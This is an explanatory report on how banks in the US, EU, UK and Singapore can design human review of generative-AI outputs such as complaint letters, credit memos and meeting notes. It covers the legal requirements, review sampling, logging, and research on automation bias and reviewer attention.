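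The stated reasons must also be the ones that led to the refusal, and a generative model can get them wrong. Suppose a scoring model rejects an applicant mainly because she has held her accounts for only a short time. A language model drafting the letter might write that her income is too low, because that reason is common in the letters it was trained on. The explanation would be fluent and specific but false, and she might spend a year trying to raise her income when she only needed to wait.

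Regulation B doesn't require anyone to review this letter, but it does require the reasons in it to be accurate. The lender could stop reviewing and still comply if it ensured accuracy another way, for example by taking the reasons directly from the scoring system and letting the language model write only the surrounding text. The lender can use evidence to change how it achieves that accuracy, but an average error rate of 1% is no defence when an applicant receives the wrong reason.

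British rules on complaint handling are similar. The FCA requires a firm to investigate each complaint competently, diligently and impartially, and to assess it fairly. The firm's final response must tell the customer about the Financial Ombudsman Service. The rules don't require a person to read the response before the firm sends it. A bank that sends letters unread would still need more than a well-written letter to show that a person or system had investigated each complaint to that standard.

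### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, and an annex to the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Two of them directly concern finance. One is evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The other is risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include motor insurance, home insurance or lending to companies.

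In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, as part of the Digital Omnibus amendments. Older compliance plans may still show the earlier date.

Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

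None of this requires a person to approve every output. The Act imposes that duty only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because the legislators left that rule out for credit and insurance, Article 14 is hard to read as imposing it generally. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A lender could therefore argue that monitoring plus the power to intervene is enough, and its error data would be relevant to that argument. It couldn't use the data to justify having no overseers.

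A tool that drafts replies to complaints isn't on the list, so Article 14 probably doesn't apply to it. Article 14 could apply if the bank also used the tool to summarise applicants' bank statements and describe how reliably each person repays, because the tool would then be helping to evaluate creditworthiness, whatever the bank called it.

### Decisions that affect individuals

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies more broadly. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

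A firm may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

A firm could try to avoid the rule by adding a person at the end and arguing that the decision was no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that somebody will repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that it merely supplied a number and that the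 lender made the decision.

The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

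The judgment concerned a score from another company, but any firm whose staff nearly always accept a model's proposals should worry about its reasoning. Suppose the complaints model ends each draft with an offer of compensation, and handlers change the offer in three cases out of 1,000. A customer could argue that the model decides and the handler only forwards the decision. The bank might reply that handlers rarely changed the offers because the offers were good. The low rate of changes is consistent with both explanations, so the bank needs other evidence that its handlers would notice a bad offer.

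### The UK's change of approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. For most significant decisions, a firm no longer needs a contract, a legal authorisation or explicit consent before it can automate. Instead, it must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

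The strict approach still applies to sensitive data. If a significant decision is based even partly on data about matters such as health, ethnicity or religion, the firm generally can't fully automate it without explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest. This matters for complaints, since customers often explain that they missed a payment because they were in hospital. If a model's refund decision takes that explanation into account, the decision is based partly on health data.

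The Act allows a firm to automate ordinary decisions and lets it choose when to involve a person. The firm can involve someone in every case before the decision is made, or it can decide automatically and offer human review afterwards to anyone who asks. The second option is usually much cheaper because most people don't ask, but some of those who don't will have been treated wrongly.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

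The UK Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", but doesn't define "meaningful". It requires firms to consider how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or don't qualify, so the scope of the definition may change.

European data protection authorities gave a fuller answer in guidelines on automated decisions, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. If a firm's staff routinely apply a system's output with no real influence on the result, the firm is still making automated decisions.

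Several drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A firm that relies on its reviewers therefore has to be able to prove what they did.

For the complaints bank, this means giving the handler the full file as well as the draft, and enough time to read both. The handler must be able to change the outcome without a manager's permission, and the bank shouldn't penalise handlers for doing so. A record of the reasons helps, particularly when the handler agreed with the model, because agreement otherwise leaves no evidence of how the handler decided. A signature after a three-minute glance would probably fail the test, and the bank would have paid for the review without getting its legal benefit.

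A simpler way to keep a person in the decision is to use the model only for drafting. At the UK firm that Dogra and colleagues described, staff decided the complaints and the model drafted the letters. If a handler reads the file, decides to refund £40 and tells the model to write the reply, a person has made the decision before the draft exists. The bank could then send the letter unread without making the decision automated, though it would still be responsible if the model wrote £400. It could therefore choose whether to check the text, subject to the rules on what the letter must contain.

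### Sorting 2,000 letters

Suppose the complaints bank is in the UK and uses its model to propose outcomes as well as write them up. Of the 2,000 weekly drafts, 1,650 acknowledge receipt, grant what the customer asked for or concern small sums. The other 350 refuse something important to the customer, such as repayment of money lost to fraud. In 60 of those, the outcome depends partly on the customer's health.

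| Letters | Number a week | What UK law asks for | What the bank may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | 1,650 | A proper investigation and an accurate letter | Whether anyone reads the letter first |
| Significant refusal, no sensitive data | 290 | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards afterwards | Which of the two to provide |
| Significant refusal, health data | 60 | Meaningful involvement, with narrow exceptions | How to organise it |

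A six-minute check of the text is probably too short for a meaningful decision on a fraud claim, so this estimate allows 15 minutes. If the bank keeps a person involved in all 350 significant refusals, that takes 87.5 hours a week. Checking a 10% sample of the other 1,650 letters, at six minutes each, adds 16.5 hours. The total is 104 hours, compared with 200 for the original full review and 20 for a flat 10% sample. The bank therefore saves about half its reviewing time, while a flat 10% sample would save 90%.

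The bank could save more time by automating the 290 refusals and offering customers a human review afterwards. If a fifth of them asked for one, and each review took half an hour, the bank would spend 29 hours on reviews instead of 72.5. Whether it should do this depends on how many of the 232 unreviewed refusals would be wrong, which the bank can't learn from the law.

These numbers are invented, and it is unclear exactly what counts as "significant". £200 may be trivial to one customer and a week's food to another. A bank that sorts letters by the sum in dispute will misclassify some, so it is safer to set the threshold low and send doubtful cases to a person.

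### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They take effect on 7 October 2027. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's overall risk. The guidelines are therefore supervisory expectations.

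The draft that MAS consulted on in November 2025 treated human oversight as one of several controls, such as testing, monitoring and change management, that a firm should apply throughout a system's life in proportion to its risk. Unlike the HKMA's circular, it didn't link having a human in the loop to an early stage.

Under the draft, a firm would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance covers how autonomous the system is and how far people are involved. Removing reviewers therefore raises the system's rating, and a higher rating calls for stronger controls elsewhere. A Singapore bank that stops reviewing its complaint letters should budget for more testing and monitoring, and base its plans on the final guidelines.

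### The rules side by side

In the table, "evidence" means the firm's own measurements of its model and its reviewers.

| Rule | Use covered | Review required | Can evidence reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (Bulletin 2026-13, SR 26-2) | Quantitative models, but not generative AI or agents | None for generative AI | Yes, since any review is the bank's choice |
| OCC framework (Bulletin 2026-54) | AI at national banks, mainly generative AI and agents | None fixed; examiners consider consequence, autonomy, reversibility and volume | Yes, but examiners may ask to see it |
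| State examiners' guide (September 2026) | AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbanks | None fixed; examiners may use its questions and risk tiers | Yes, but examiners may ask to see it |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Brokers' messages to more than 25 retail investors in 30 days | Prior approval by a registered principal, with exceptions | No |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Brokers' correspondence | Risk-based review, with a record | Partly; the firm can read fewer items but must keep supervising |
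| Regulation B | Refusals of credit in the US | None, but the reasons must be specific and true | Yes for the review, no for the accuracy |
| FCA complaint rules | Complaints to UK financial firms | None for the letter, but the investigation must be competent and fair | Yes for the review, no for the investigation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027) | Individuals' credit scoring; life and health insurance pricing | Effective oversight by competent people, not approval of every output | Partly; it can affect the form of oversight but can't end it |
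| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects in the EU | Meaningful involvement, unless an exception applies; human intervention on request under the contract and consent exceptions | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects in the UK | Human intervention on request; meaningful involvement beforehand for most decisions using sensitive data | No, but for other decisions the firm can choose review afterwards |
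| MAS guidelines (from 7 October 2027) | AI at financial institutions in Singapore | Oversight in proportion to risk, on the approach in the 2025 draft | Probably, if other controls are strong enough for MAS |

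## Setting up the review

Once the complaints bank knows which reviews the law requires, it can design the rest. It ranks its uses of generative AI, chooses which outputs a person will read, and decides what that person should check and record.

In this example, a complaint handler investigates and decides each case before the model drafts the reply, so the handler only has to check the text. The bank gives handlers a screen that shows the source of each fact beside the draft, which cuts the time per check from the six minutes assumed so far to four. Checking 2,000 replies a week then takes about 133 hours, the work of three or four full-time staff.

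The same bank uses generative AI in two other ways. One model drafts 40 credit memos a week. These internal papers set out the case for and against lending to a company. Another model turns recordings of 600 client meetings a week into notes for the bank's investment advisers.

### Ranking the uses

The bank can rank the three uses by the harm one error would do, whether anyone can undo it, who sees the output, and how many outputs there are. These factors are close to the OCC's, but audience replaces autonomy because none of the three models acts by itself.

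| | Complaint replies | Credit memos | Meeting notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one material error | Usually small, occasionally severe | Possibly a bad loan of several million pounds | Usually a forgotten task |
| Can the bank undo it? | Usually, with an apology and a payment | Rarely, once the company has the money | Usually, if somebody notices |
| Who sees the output | The customer | A loan committee | The adviser who was at the meeting |
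| Number a week | 2,000 | 40 | 600 |
| Minutes to check one | 4 | 90 | 2 |
| Hours a week for full review | 133 | 60 | 20 |

Letting harm and reversibility set the minimum level of review makes more sense than scoring each factor from one to five and adding up the scores. Adding up the scores would rank credit memos too low, because their small number and internal audience would offset the size of the possible loss. A memo that gives a company's debt as £12 million instead of £21 million could do just as much harm if the bank writes only 40 memos a week. Volume is still useful for working out how many reviewers the bank needs and how far a fault could spread before somebody stopped it.

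Audience is hard to score. The experienced lenders on a loan committee may question an odd figure, while a customer can't be expected to know the bank's fee rules. But the committee reads the memo because it doesn't have time to read the company's accounts.

A single tool can also have uses that rank differently. Most meeting notes are harmless reminders, but some record a client's instruction. Suppose a client whose shares have fallen jokes, "Maybe I should just sell the lot." A transcript records the words but not the tone, so the note may list the sale as an action for the adviser. The bank should rank notes that contain instructions separately from the rest.

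The most detailed advice on this kind of ranking is in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which ten of Singapore's banks contributed to and the association released in March 2026. It recommends setting the level of human supervision by factors such as materiality, impact, subject matter, data sources and complexity. In its examples, directing a user to a form may need only periodic oversight, while approving a reimbursement may need comprehensive review. A single chatbot could do both, which is another reason to rank tasks rather than tools. The handbook also recommends that a bank not deploy a use if it lacks the resources to do so responsibly. If a complaint reply took 20 minutes to write and a proper check took 18, using a model to draft it would probably fail that test.

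A second Singaporean source is Project MindForge, an industry initiative led by MAS. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) reports that a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms produced three documents, including a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies. Under the handbook, as summarised in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, a firm identifies its uses of AI, assesses how much each one matters and keeps an inventory. A separate part covers controls over a system's life.

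A ranking can easily miss whether the firm's own experts can validate the output before anyone uses it, a question that Kaiser, Chan and Zahoruiko raise in *Adopting generative AI in banking*, a white paper from Deutsche Bank and the software company Kodex AI. If the complaints model can reply in Polish but no handler reads Polish, the bank can't review those letters, however highly it ranks them. It has to hire someone who does, pay for translation or keep the model to languages its staff know. Kaiser et al. also suggest that where 98% accuracy isn't good enough, a firm may need a different technology as its main solution. For complaint letters, ordinary software could insert the fee and the model could write only the sentences around it.

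### Choosing which outputs to read

The bank can review every draft before release, review a random sample before release, review only flagged cases, or check letters after release. To compare these options, suppose that 100 of the 2,000 weekly drafts contain a material error, and that 35 of those 100 are among the 350 drafts that refuse the customer something important. The table is based on the overly optimistic assumption that handlers find every error in the letters they read. The next section deals with catch rates.

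| Type of review | Letters read | Hours a week | Wrong letters that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review before release | 2,000 | 133 | 0 |
| Random 10% before release | 200 | 13 | 90 |
| Flagged refusals only | 350 | 23 | 65 |
| Random 10% after release | 200 | 13 | 100, of which the bank later corrects 10 |

Full review is the only option that gives a person a chance to stop every error. It also produces evidence fastest, because each letter adds an entry to the bank's records. Its drawbacks are cost and the risk that reviewers stop paying attention.

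A random sample stops few errors, but it lets the bank estimate how common they are, as long as every letter is equally likely to be chosen. If handlers choose the letters themselves, they may choose short ones.

Flagged review stops the most errors per hour of work. Handlers who read only the refusals stop about 1.5 errors an hour, twice as many as under full review, because refusals contain errors twice as often in this example. The bank can set the flags from facts about the case, such as the sum in dispute, a refusal, a bereavement or a customer's illness. However, nobody reads the other 1,650 letters, so a new kind of error could go unnoticed there. The bank should therefore add a small random sample of the unflagged letters. With a 10% sample, handlers would read 515 letters in about 34 hours and stop roughly 40 of the 100 errors.

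Checking a sample of letters after release is only slightly worse than checking it before release. Both leave 90 wrong letters uncorrected. When the check comes after release, customers receive the ten wrong letters in the sample and then get a correction, but no letter waits for a reviewer. The reviewer can also see how the customer responded. This suits outputs that the bank can easily correct. It doesn't suit a letter telling a customer to move money by Friday, because the customer might act before the correction arrives.

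The Association of Banks in Singapore accepts most of this range. Its handbook provides for checking a random sample or every output, depending on risk, and allows a person to do the full check in real time or afterwards. For document summaries, it suggests that the system's owner or an expert verify a sample periodically. For very high-risk uses, it suggests considering a mandatory check of all the data the model extracts.

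Credit memos justify full review before release. If the bank read only a tenth of them, it would save 54 hours a week, worth about £168,000 a year at £60 an hour. One £2 million loss from an unchecked memo would wipe out nearly 12 years of those savings. The bank therefore has little to gain from reading fewer memos, although it might make each check quicker. A prototype built by Erste Bank, an Austrian lender, could help. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes how a language model assists reviewers by checking the documents behind a corporate loan against Erste's lending policies.

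The adviser who attended the meeting is the obvious reviewer for ordinary notes and can correct them after they enter the client's record. The adviser should do this the same day, because the check depends partly on memory. Notes that contain an instruction need a check before anybody acts on them.

For complaint replies, the bank starts with full review because it doesn't yet know its own error rate. The figure of 100 wrong drafts a week is an assumption, and the real number could be 10 or 300.

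### Checking one letter

The reviewer needs a fixed order of work, because a well-written draft makes it easy to skip steps. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on testing language models for finance, describes several ways an answer can fail, all of which a spelling and tone check would miss. The answer may be correct but incomplete, fluent but poorly grounded in its sources, concise but missing information about risk, or helpful but contrary to policy.

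Suppose a customer complains that the bank charged her two overdraft fees and then kept her on hold for 40 minutes. The file shows fees of £25 each on 3 March and 3 April. The handler decides to refund both and pay her £30 for the wait, £80 in total. The model drafts a polite letter of apology that refunds "the £35 fee charged on 3 March" and offers £30 for the wait.

The reviewer reads the complaint and the decision before the draft. This gives her a list of what the letter has to cover: two fees, one long wait and a total of £80. If she read the draft first, she would probably judge it on what it contains.

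She then checks each factual claim and figure against its source. The source must be the original record, not a summary by the same model, because any error in the summary would also appear in the letter. The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends putting links beside a model's answers so that users can look at the source material, but the reviewer still has to judge whether each link leads to the right source. In this case, the link beside "£35" opens last year's fee table, which shows £35, while the account statement shows £25.

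The reviewer can't use links to find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. She goes back to her list and finds that the draft never mentions the April fee.

The reviewer next checks suitability, meaning whether the letter suits this customer and this case. A reply to someone who has just lost a parent shouldn't open with a cheerful line about the bank's app. Dogra and colleagues cite a 2022 FCA survey in which 47% of people showed some characteristic of vulnerability, and warn that a poor tone could send more cases to the ombudsman. In an investment firm, the reviewer would also check whether any product recommended in the letter fits the client's aims and tolerance for loss.

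Last, she checks the required wording. The draft omits the paragraph on the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. The service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* sets out the principle that firms' use of AI must not compromise the ability to challenge an outcome, and a customer who doesn't know about the service can't use it. Ordinary software is well suited to inserting standard paragraphs like this, which would leave the reviewer one less thing to check.

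The reviewer then has four choices:

- **Approve** the draft if nothing needs to change.
- **Edit** it if the faults are local, like those in this letter.
- **Reject** it if the draft misunderstands the case, because correcting individual sentences may leave the misunderstanding in place. A handler then writes the letter from scratch.
- **Escalate** if the problem is beyond the reviewer's authority or may affect other customers.

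Here the reviewer should edit the letter to correct the fee and escalate by reporting that the model is using last year's fee table, since other drafts probably contain the same £35 figure. The Association of Banks in Singapore says escalation includes contacting the people affected to correct what they have already received. A reviewer who can only approve or edit cannot start that process.

Four minutes is just enough if reading the complaint takes one minute, checking each of twenty facts takes six seconds, and the remaining checks take another minute. If the reviewer has to search for each source and this doubles the time per fact, the total rises to six minutes, so the screen with the links saves about 67 hours a week. A letter like the one above takes longer because the reviewer also has to rewrite two sentences and report a fault, so the bank should treat four minutes as an average.

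### What the log must hold

When the bank eventually wants to show that it can safely read fewer letters, its evidence will come largely from records it made while reading all of them. The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends documenting what reviewers do and the results. A bank can't reconstruct most of this later, so the log has to be complete from the first day. The entry for the letter above might look like this:

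| What the bank records | Entry for this letter | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version in use since 1 April | Separates results before and after an update |
| Prompt | Template for fee complaints, second version | Shows which instructions produced the error |
| Sources supplied | Customer's file; last year's fee table | Shows whether the model had the right facts |
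| Reason for review | Full review | Keeps random samples apart from flagged cases |
| Draft and final text | Both, in full | Shows the exact edit |
| Reviewer and action | Handler 14; edited and escalated | Shows who decided what |
| Error type | One wrong figure; two omissions | Shows which errors are common |
| Severity | Material, not serious | Keeps serious errors in a separate count |
| Time spent | 7 minutes | Tests the four-minute estimate |

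A bank can easily overlook the model version when a supplier runs the model. Fintech News Singapore, describing the MindForge handbook, notes that suppliers may change AI products a firm is already using. If the bank logs only the product's name, it may average three months of results from one model with three months from another and treat the average as the current model's performance. The bank's contract should require the supplier to announce each change.

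The sources in the log allow the bank to find the cause of the error. The model wrote £35 instead of £25 because it correctly copied the figure from a document that the bank should have replaced. Without the sources, the bank might conclude that the model had invented the number.

Reviewers must also separate corrections from preferences. One handler may change "We are sorry" to "I am sorry" in every letter. If the bank counted every edited letter as wrong, it could report an error rate of 40% when only 5% of drafts contained a material error. The reviewer should therefore choose an error type and severity for each edit, with "style only" as an option. Recording severity is especially important because "wrong date" could describe either a misprinted letterhead or a missed repayment deadline.

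Keeping all this can conflict with data protection, because customers' files contain sensitive information that firms should not hold longer than necessary. The "know your customer" tool that Dogra and colleagues describe runs in an environment that retains nothing after 30 days. But Kaiser and colleagues expect firms to keep prompts for audits and investigations, and possibly for as long as regulators require records. A bank that deletes its prompts after 30 days can't use them in October to investigate an error from March. One solution is to copy the log into the complaints system, which already holds the customer's file under its own retention and access rules, and let the model's environment delete its copy.

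### What banks have published about their own reviews

Several financial firms have described similar systems. At the UK firm in Dogra and colleagues' report, staff check the model's output, including its tone of voice and whether it follows the ombudsman's guidelines. Average handling time fell by 30–50%. The firm is considering spending some of the saved time talking to customers.

*Operationalising LLMs for Compliance-Critical Letter Writing in Financial Services* describes a major UK bank's system that has produced tens of thousands of replies to complaints since November 2024. During development, drafting time fell by 62% and letter quality rose by 30%. The bank has since doubled its rate of resolving complaints within three days. A second language model continuously assesses the letters for compliance.

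Nationwide, a British building society, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help staff write letters to customers. Payment Expert's *Nationwide promises ‘Copilot, not autopilot’ with AI strategy* (2025) reports that the time per letter fell from 45 minutes to between 10 and 15. The complaints bank's estimate of four minutes per letter may therefore be too low, although Nationwide's figure presumably includes work besides checking, such as instructing the model and rewriting its draft. If the bank's letters took 12 minutes each, full review would take 400 hours a week instead of 133. The bank should time some real checks before it sets the budget.

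NatWest gives its model more of the work. Its AI agent investigates a complaint across several data sources and presents a summary to a complaint handler, who must approve it. In May 2026 the bank was still testing the agent with the FCA, according to Paul Dongha, its head of responsible AI. People and automated tools check the agent's output for accuracy, coherence and hallucinations, and the bank tracks its performance daily. The handler's task is harder than at the example bank, because someone who sees only the agent's summary may not notice that it left out a phone call, while someone who investigated the case would know what the file contains. The approval is a much better check if the handler can open the underlying records and sometimes does. Quinn (2026) reports separately that AI saved NatWest's retail staff more than 70,000 hours through call summaries and faster complaint handling,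 but doesn't show how much of that came from complaints.

The best-documented tool for meeting notes is Debrief, which Morgan Stanley (2024) introduced for its financial advisers. With the client's consent, it writes notes on a meeting, lists follow-up tasks, drafts an email to the client and saves a note in the bank's client records. The adviser can edit the email and decides whether to send it. The research firm Celent says advisers also review and edit the notes, and that 15,000 advisers have access to the tool. An email that the adviser ignores is not sent, but OpenAI, which supplies the models, says the notes enter client records automatically. If an adviser forgets to check a note, a mistake may stay in the record until someone relies on it.

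One adviser in the pilot estimated that Debrief saved 30 minutes a meeting, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area. The whole division holds about a million Zoom calls a year, according to the same report. That is about 67 calls for each of 15,000 advisers, so Debrief would save each adviser around 33 hours a year even if every call were a client meeting and the estimate held for everyone. The estimate is one person's impression, and the adviser may not have subtracted the time it takes to check the notes properly.

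The MindForge case studies include CodeBuddy, a coding assistant at the Singaporean bank DBS. Yeo lists human oversight, strict data controls and phased deployment among its safeguards. Code is easier to check than a letter in one respect, because a developer can run it to see whether it works.

Nearly all the published results concern time, which is easy to measure, but a reviewer who approved everything unread would improve all of those figures. None of them shows how many wrong letters reached customers. The complaints bank would need that number before it could use another firm's experience to justify reading fewer of its own letters.

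### Common faults in the design

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, June 2026) reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about bored staff missing the mistakes of models that are usually right. Some of this boredom is unavoidable. If 5% of drafts contain a material error, a handler who spends four minutes on each letter will come across one every 80 minutes on average. If a better model cuts the rate to 1%, the gap grows to almost seven hours. But a bank can make the problem much worse by designing the review badly.

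The simplest mistake is to add review to people's jobs without reducing their other work. If 20 handlers share the 133 hours, each needs nearly seven hours a week for review, so a manager who leaves their other targets unchanged has allowed no time for it. Sharing the work is otherwise a good idea, since nobody then has to check letters all day.

Reviewers also need quick access to the sources. A handler who sees only the draft can judge whether it reads well and perhaps whether a figure looks odd, but a £35 overdraft fee looks plausible even if it is wrong. If opening the account statement means logging in to another system and waiting half a minute, handlers will do it for the first few letters and then only when something looks wrong.

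Judging reviewers on speed undermines the rest of the setup. A target of 20 letters an hour leaves three minutes for a four-minute check, and reviewers are most likely to skip the search for omissions, because the letter looks finished without it. A handler who takes seven minutes to find the outdated fee table would look like the worst performer of the day. The bank should use the times in the log to plan staffing and to look into approvals that took only seconds. It should judge individual reviewers by whether they find errors.

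Finally, the screen's design can bias the reviewer towards approval. If "approve" is already selected and one keystroke sends the letter, while an edit opens a form with six compulsory fields, a tired handler may decide that a small error doesn't matter. The bank can leave every option unselected, keep the edit form short and allow approval only after the handler has opened the complaint and the file. Before approval, it could also ask the handler for a few words on what they checked. At ten seconds a letter, this would add less than six hours of work a week.

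## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The complaints bank's log will soon contain thousands of approvals, but each entry looks the same whether the handler read the complaint, the file and the draft or only the first line. Recorded time isn't reliable evidence of careful review either, because a handler who took four minutes over a letter may have been on the phone.

Firms with far more at stake have released work without checking it well enough. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report containing AI-generated inaccuracies, according to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*. AB Magazine's *AI content review is crucial* argues that firms probably do review such work, but that their reviews are too vague to detect hallucinations because they were designed to find human mistakes such as a wrong calculation.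 It adds that an analytical review, which checks whether figures are plausible, would have exposed a US$200 billion error at EY.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence. Review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the text is fluent. The bank can find out which kind it has by giving its handlers drafts with errors it already knows about. Understanding why conscientious people miss errors helps in designing that test well.

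### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

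| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Rating a mammogram takes judgment, but people also accept wrong answers when they have the information to work out the right one. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had.

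When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had set the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. Goulas and colleagues estimated the increase at 22% using regression. When the 5 was too generous, believing that an AI had set it made no detectable difference. A bank could test for the same pattern by giving its handlers drafts that understate the customer's compensation as well as drafts that overstate it.

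Some professionals lean the other way. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. Those who had AI advice knew which kind it was.

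Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, but not very likely to follow either one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow a machine algorithm aversion. Yet participants advised by the generic AI, which favoured men, also favoured men, whereas those deciding alone had favoured women. Their frequent overrides did not remove the AI's bias, which supports Green's doubts about oversight policies.

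The Illinois CPA Society's *Digital Exclusives 2026* (2026) describes experienced auditors who discount AI-supported advice, partly because they feel it threatens their standing as experts. The bank therefore can't assume that its handlers trust the model too much, or that sceptical handlers will catch the model's errors.

### What happens when errors become rare

The low-prevalence effect is the finding that people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues first tested it by asking people to search images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

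Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two reasons why somebody might miss more targets. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. If H is the share of targets reported, F is the share of false alarms among clean items, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

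$$\text{sensitivity} = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Suppose a handler catches 84% of wrong letters and wrongly flags 16% of good ones. Her sensitivity is 2 and her criterion is 0. If errors become rare and her criterion rises to 0.5 while her sensitivity stays the same, she catches only 69% of wrong letters and wrongly flags 7% of good ones. She can still tell wrong letters from good ones as well as before, but she needs to be surer before she flags one.

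Caruso and colleagues found this pattern across the studies. The criterion changed by a large amount (1.8 standard deviations), with no reliable change in sensitivity. They found no clear difference between professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, and novices. Effects were larger in smaller studies, so the average is probably too high.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. Both explanations may be right, and they call for different remedies.

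The bank's reviewers may therefore get worse at finding the remaining errors as its model improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a similar effect among 181 recruiters who assessed job applications with help from an AI. Those who had the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those who had the worse one.

A better model will usually mean that fewer wrong letters reach customers, even if handlers catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose 100 of the bank's 2,000 weekly drafts are wrong and handlers catch 80% of them, so 20 wrong letters go out. If a new model makes only 30 errors a week, handlers would have to catch less than a third of them for more than 20 to go out. But the same hours of review would achieve much less, because at a catch rate of 70% they would stop 21 errors a week instead of 80.

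### Whether a person improves on the model

A reviewer can also introduce errors by changing output that was correct. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the better of the two alone.

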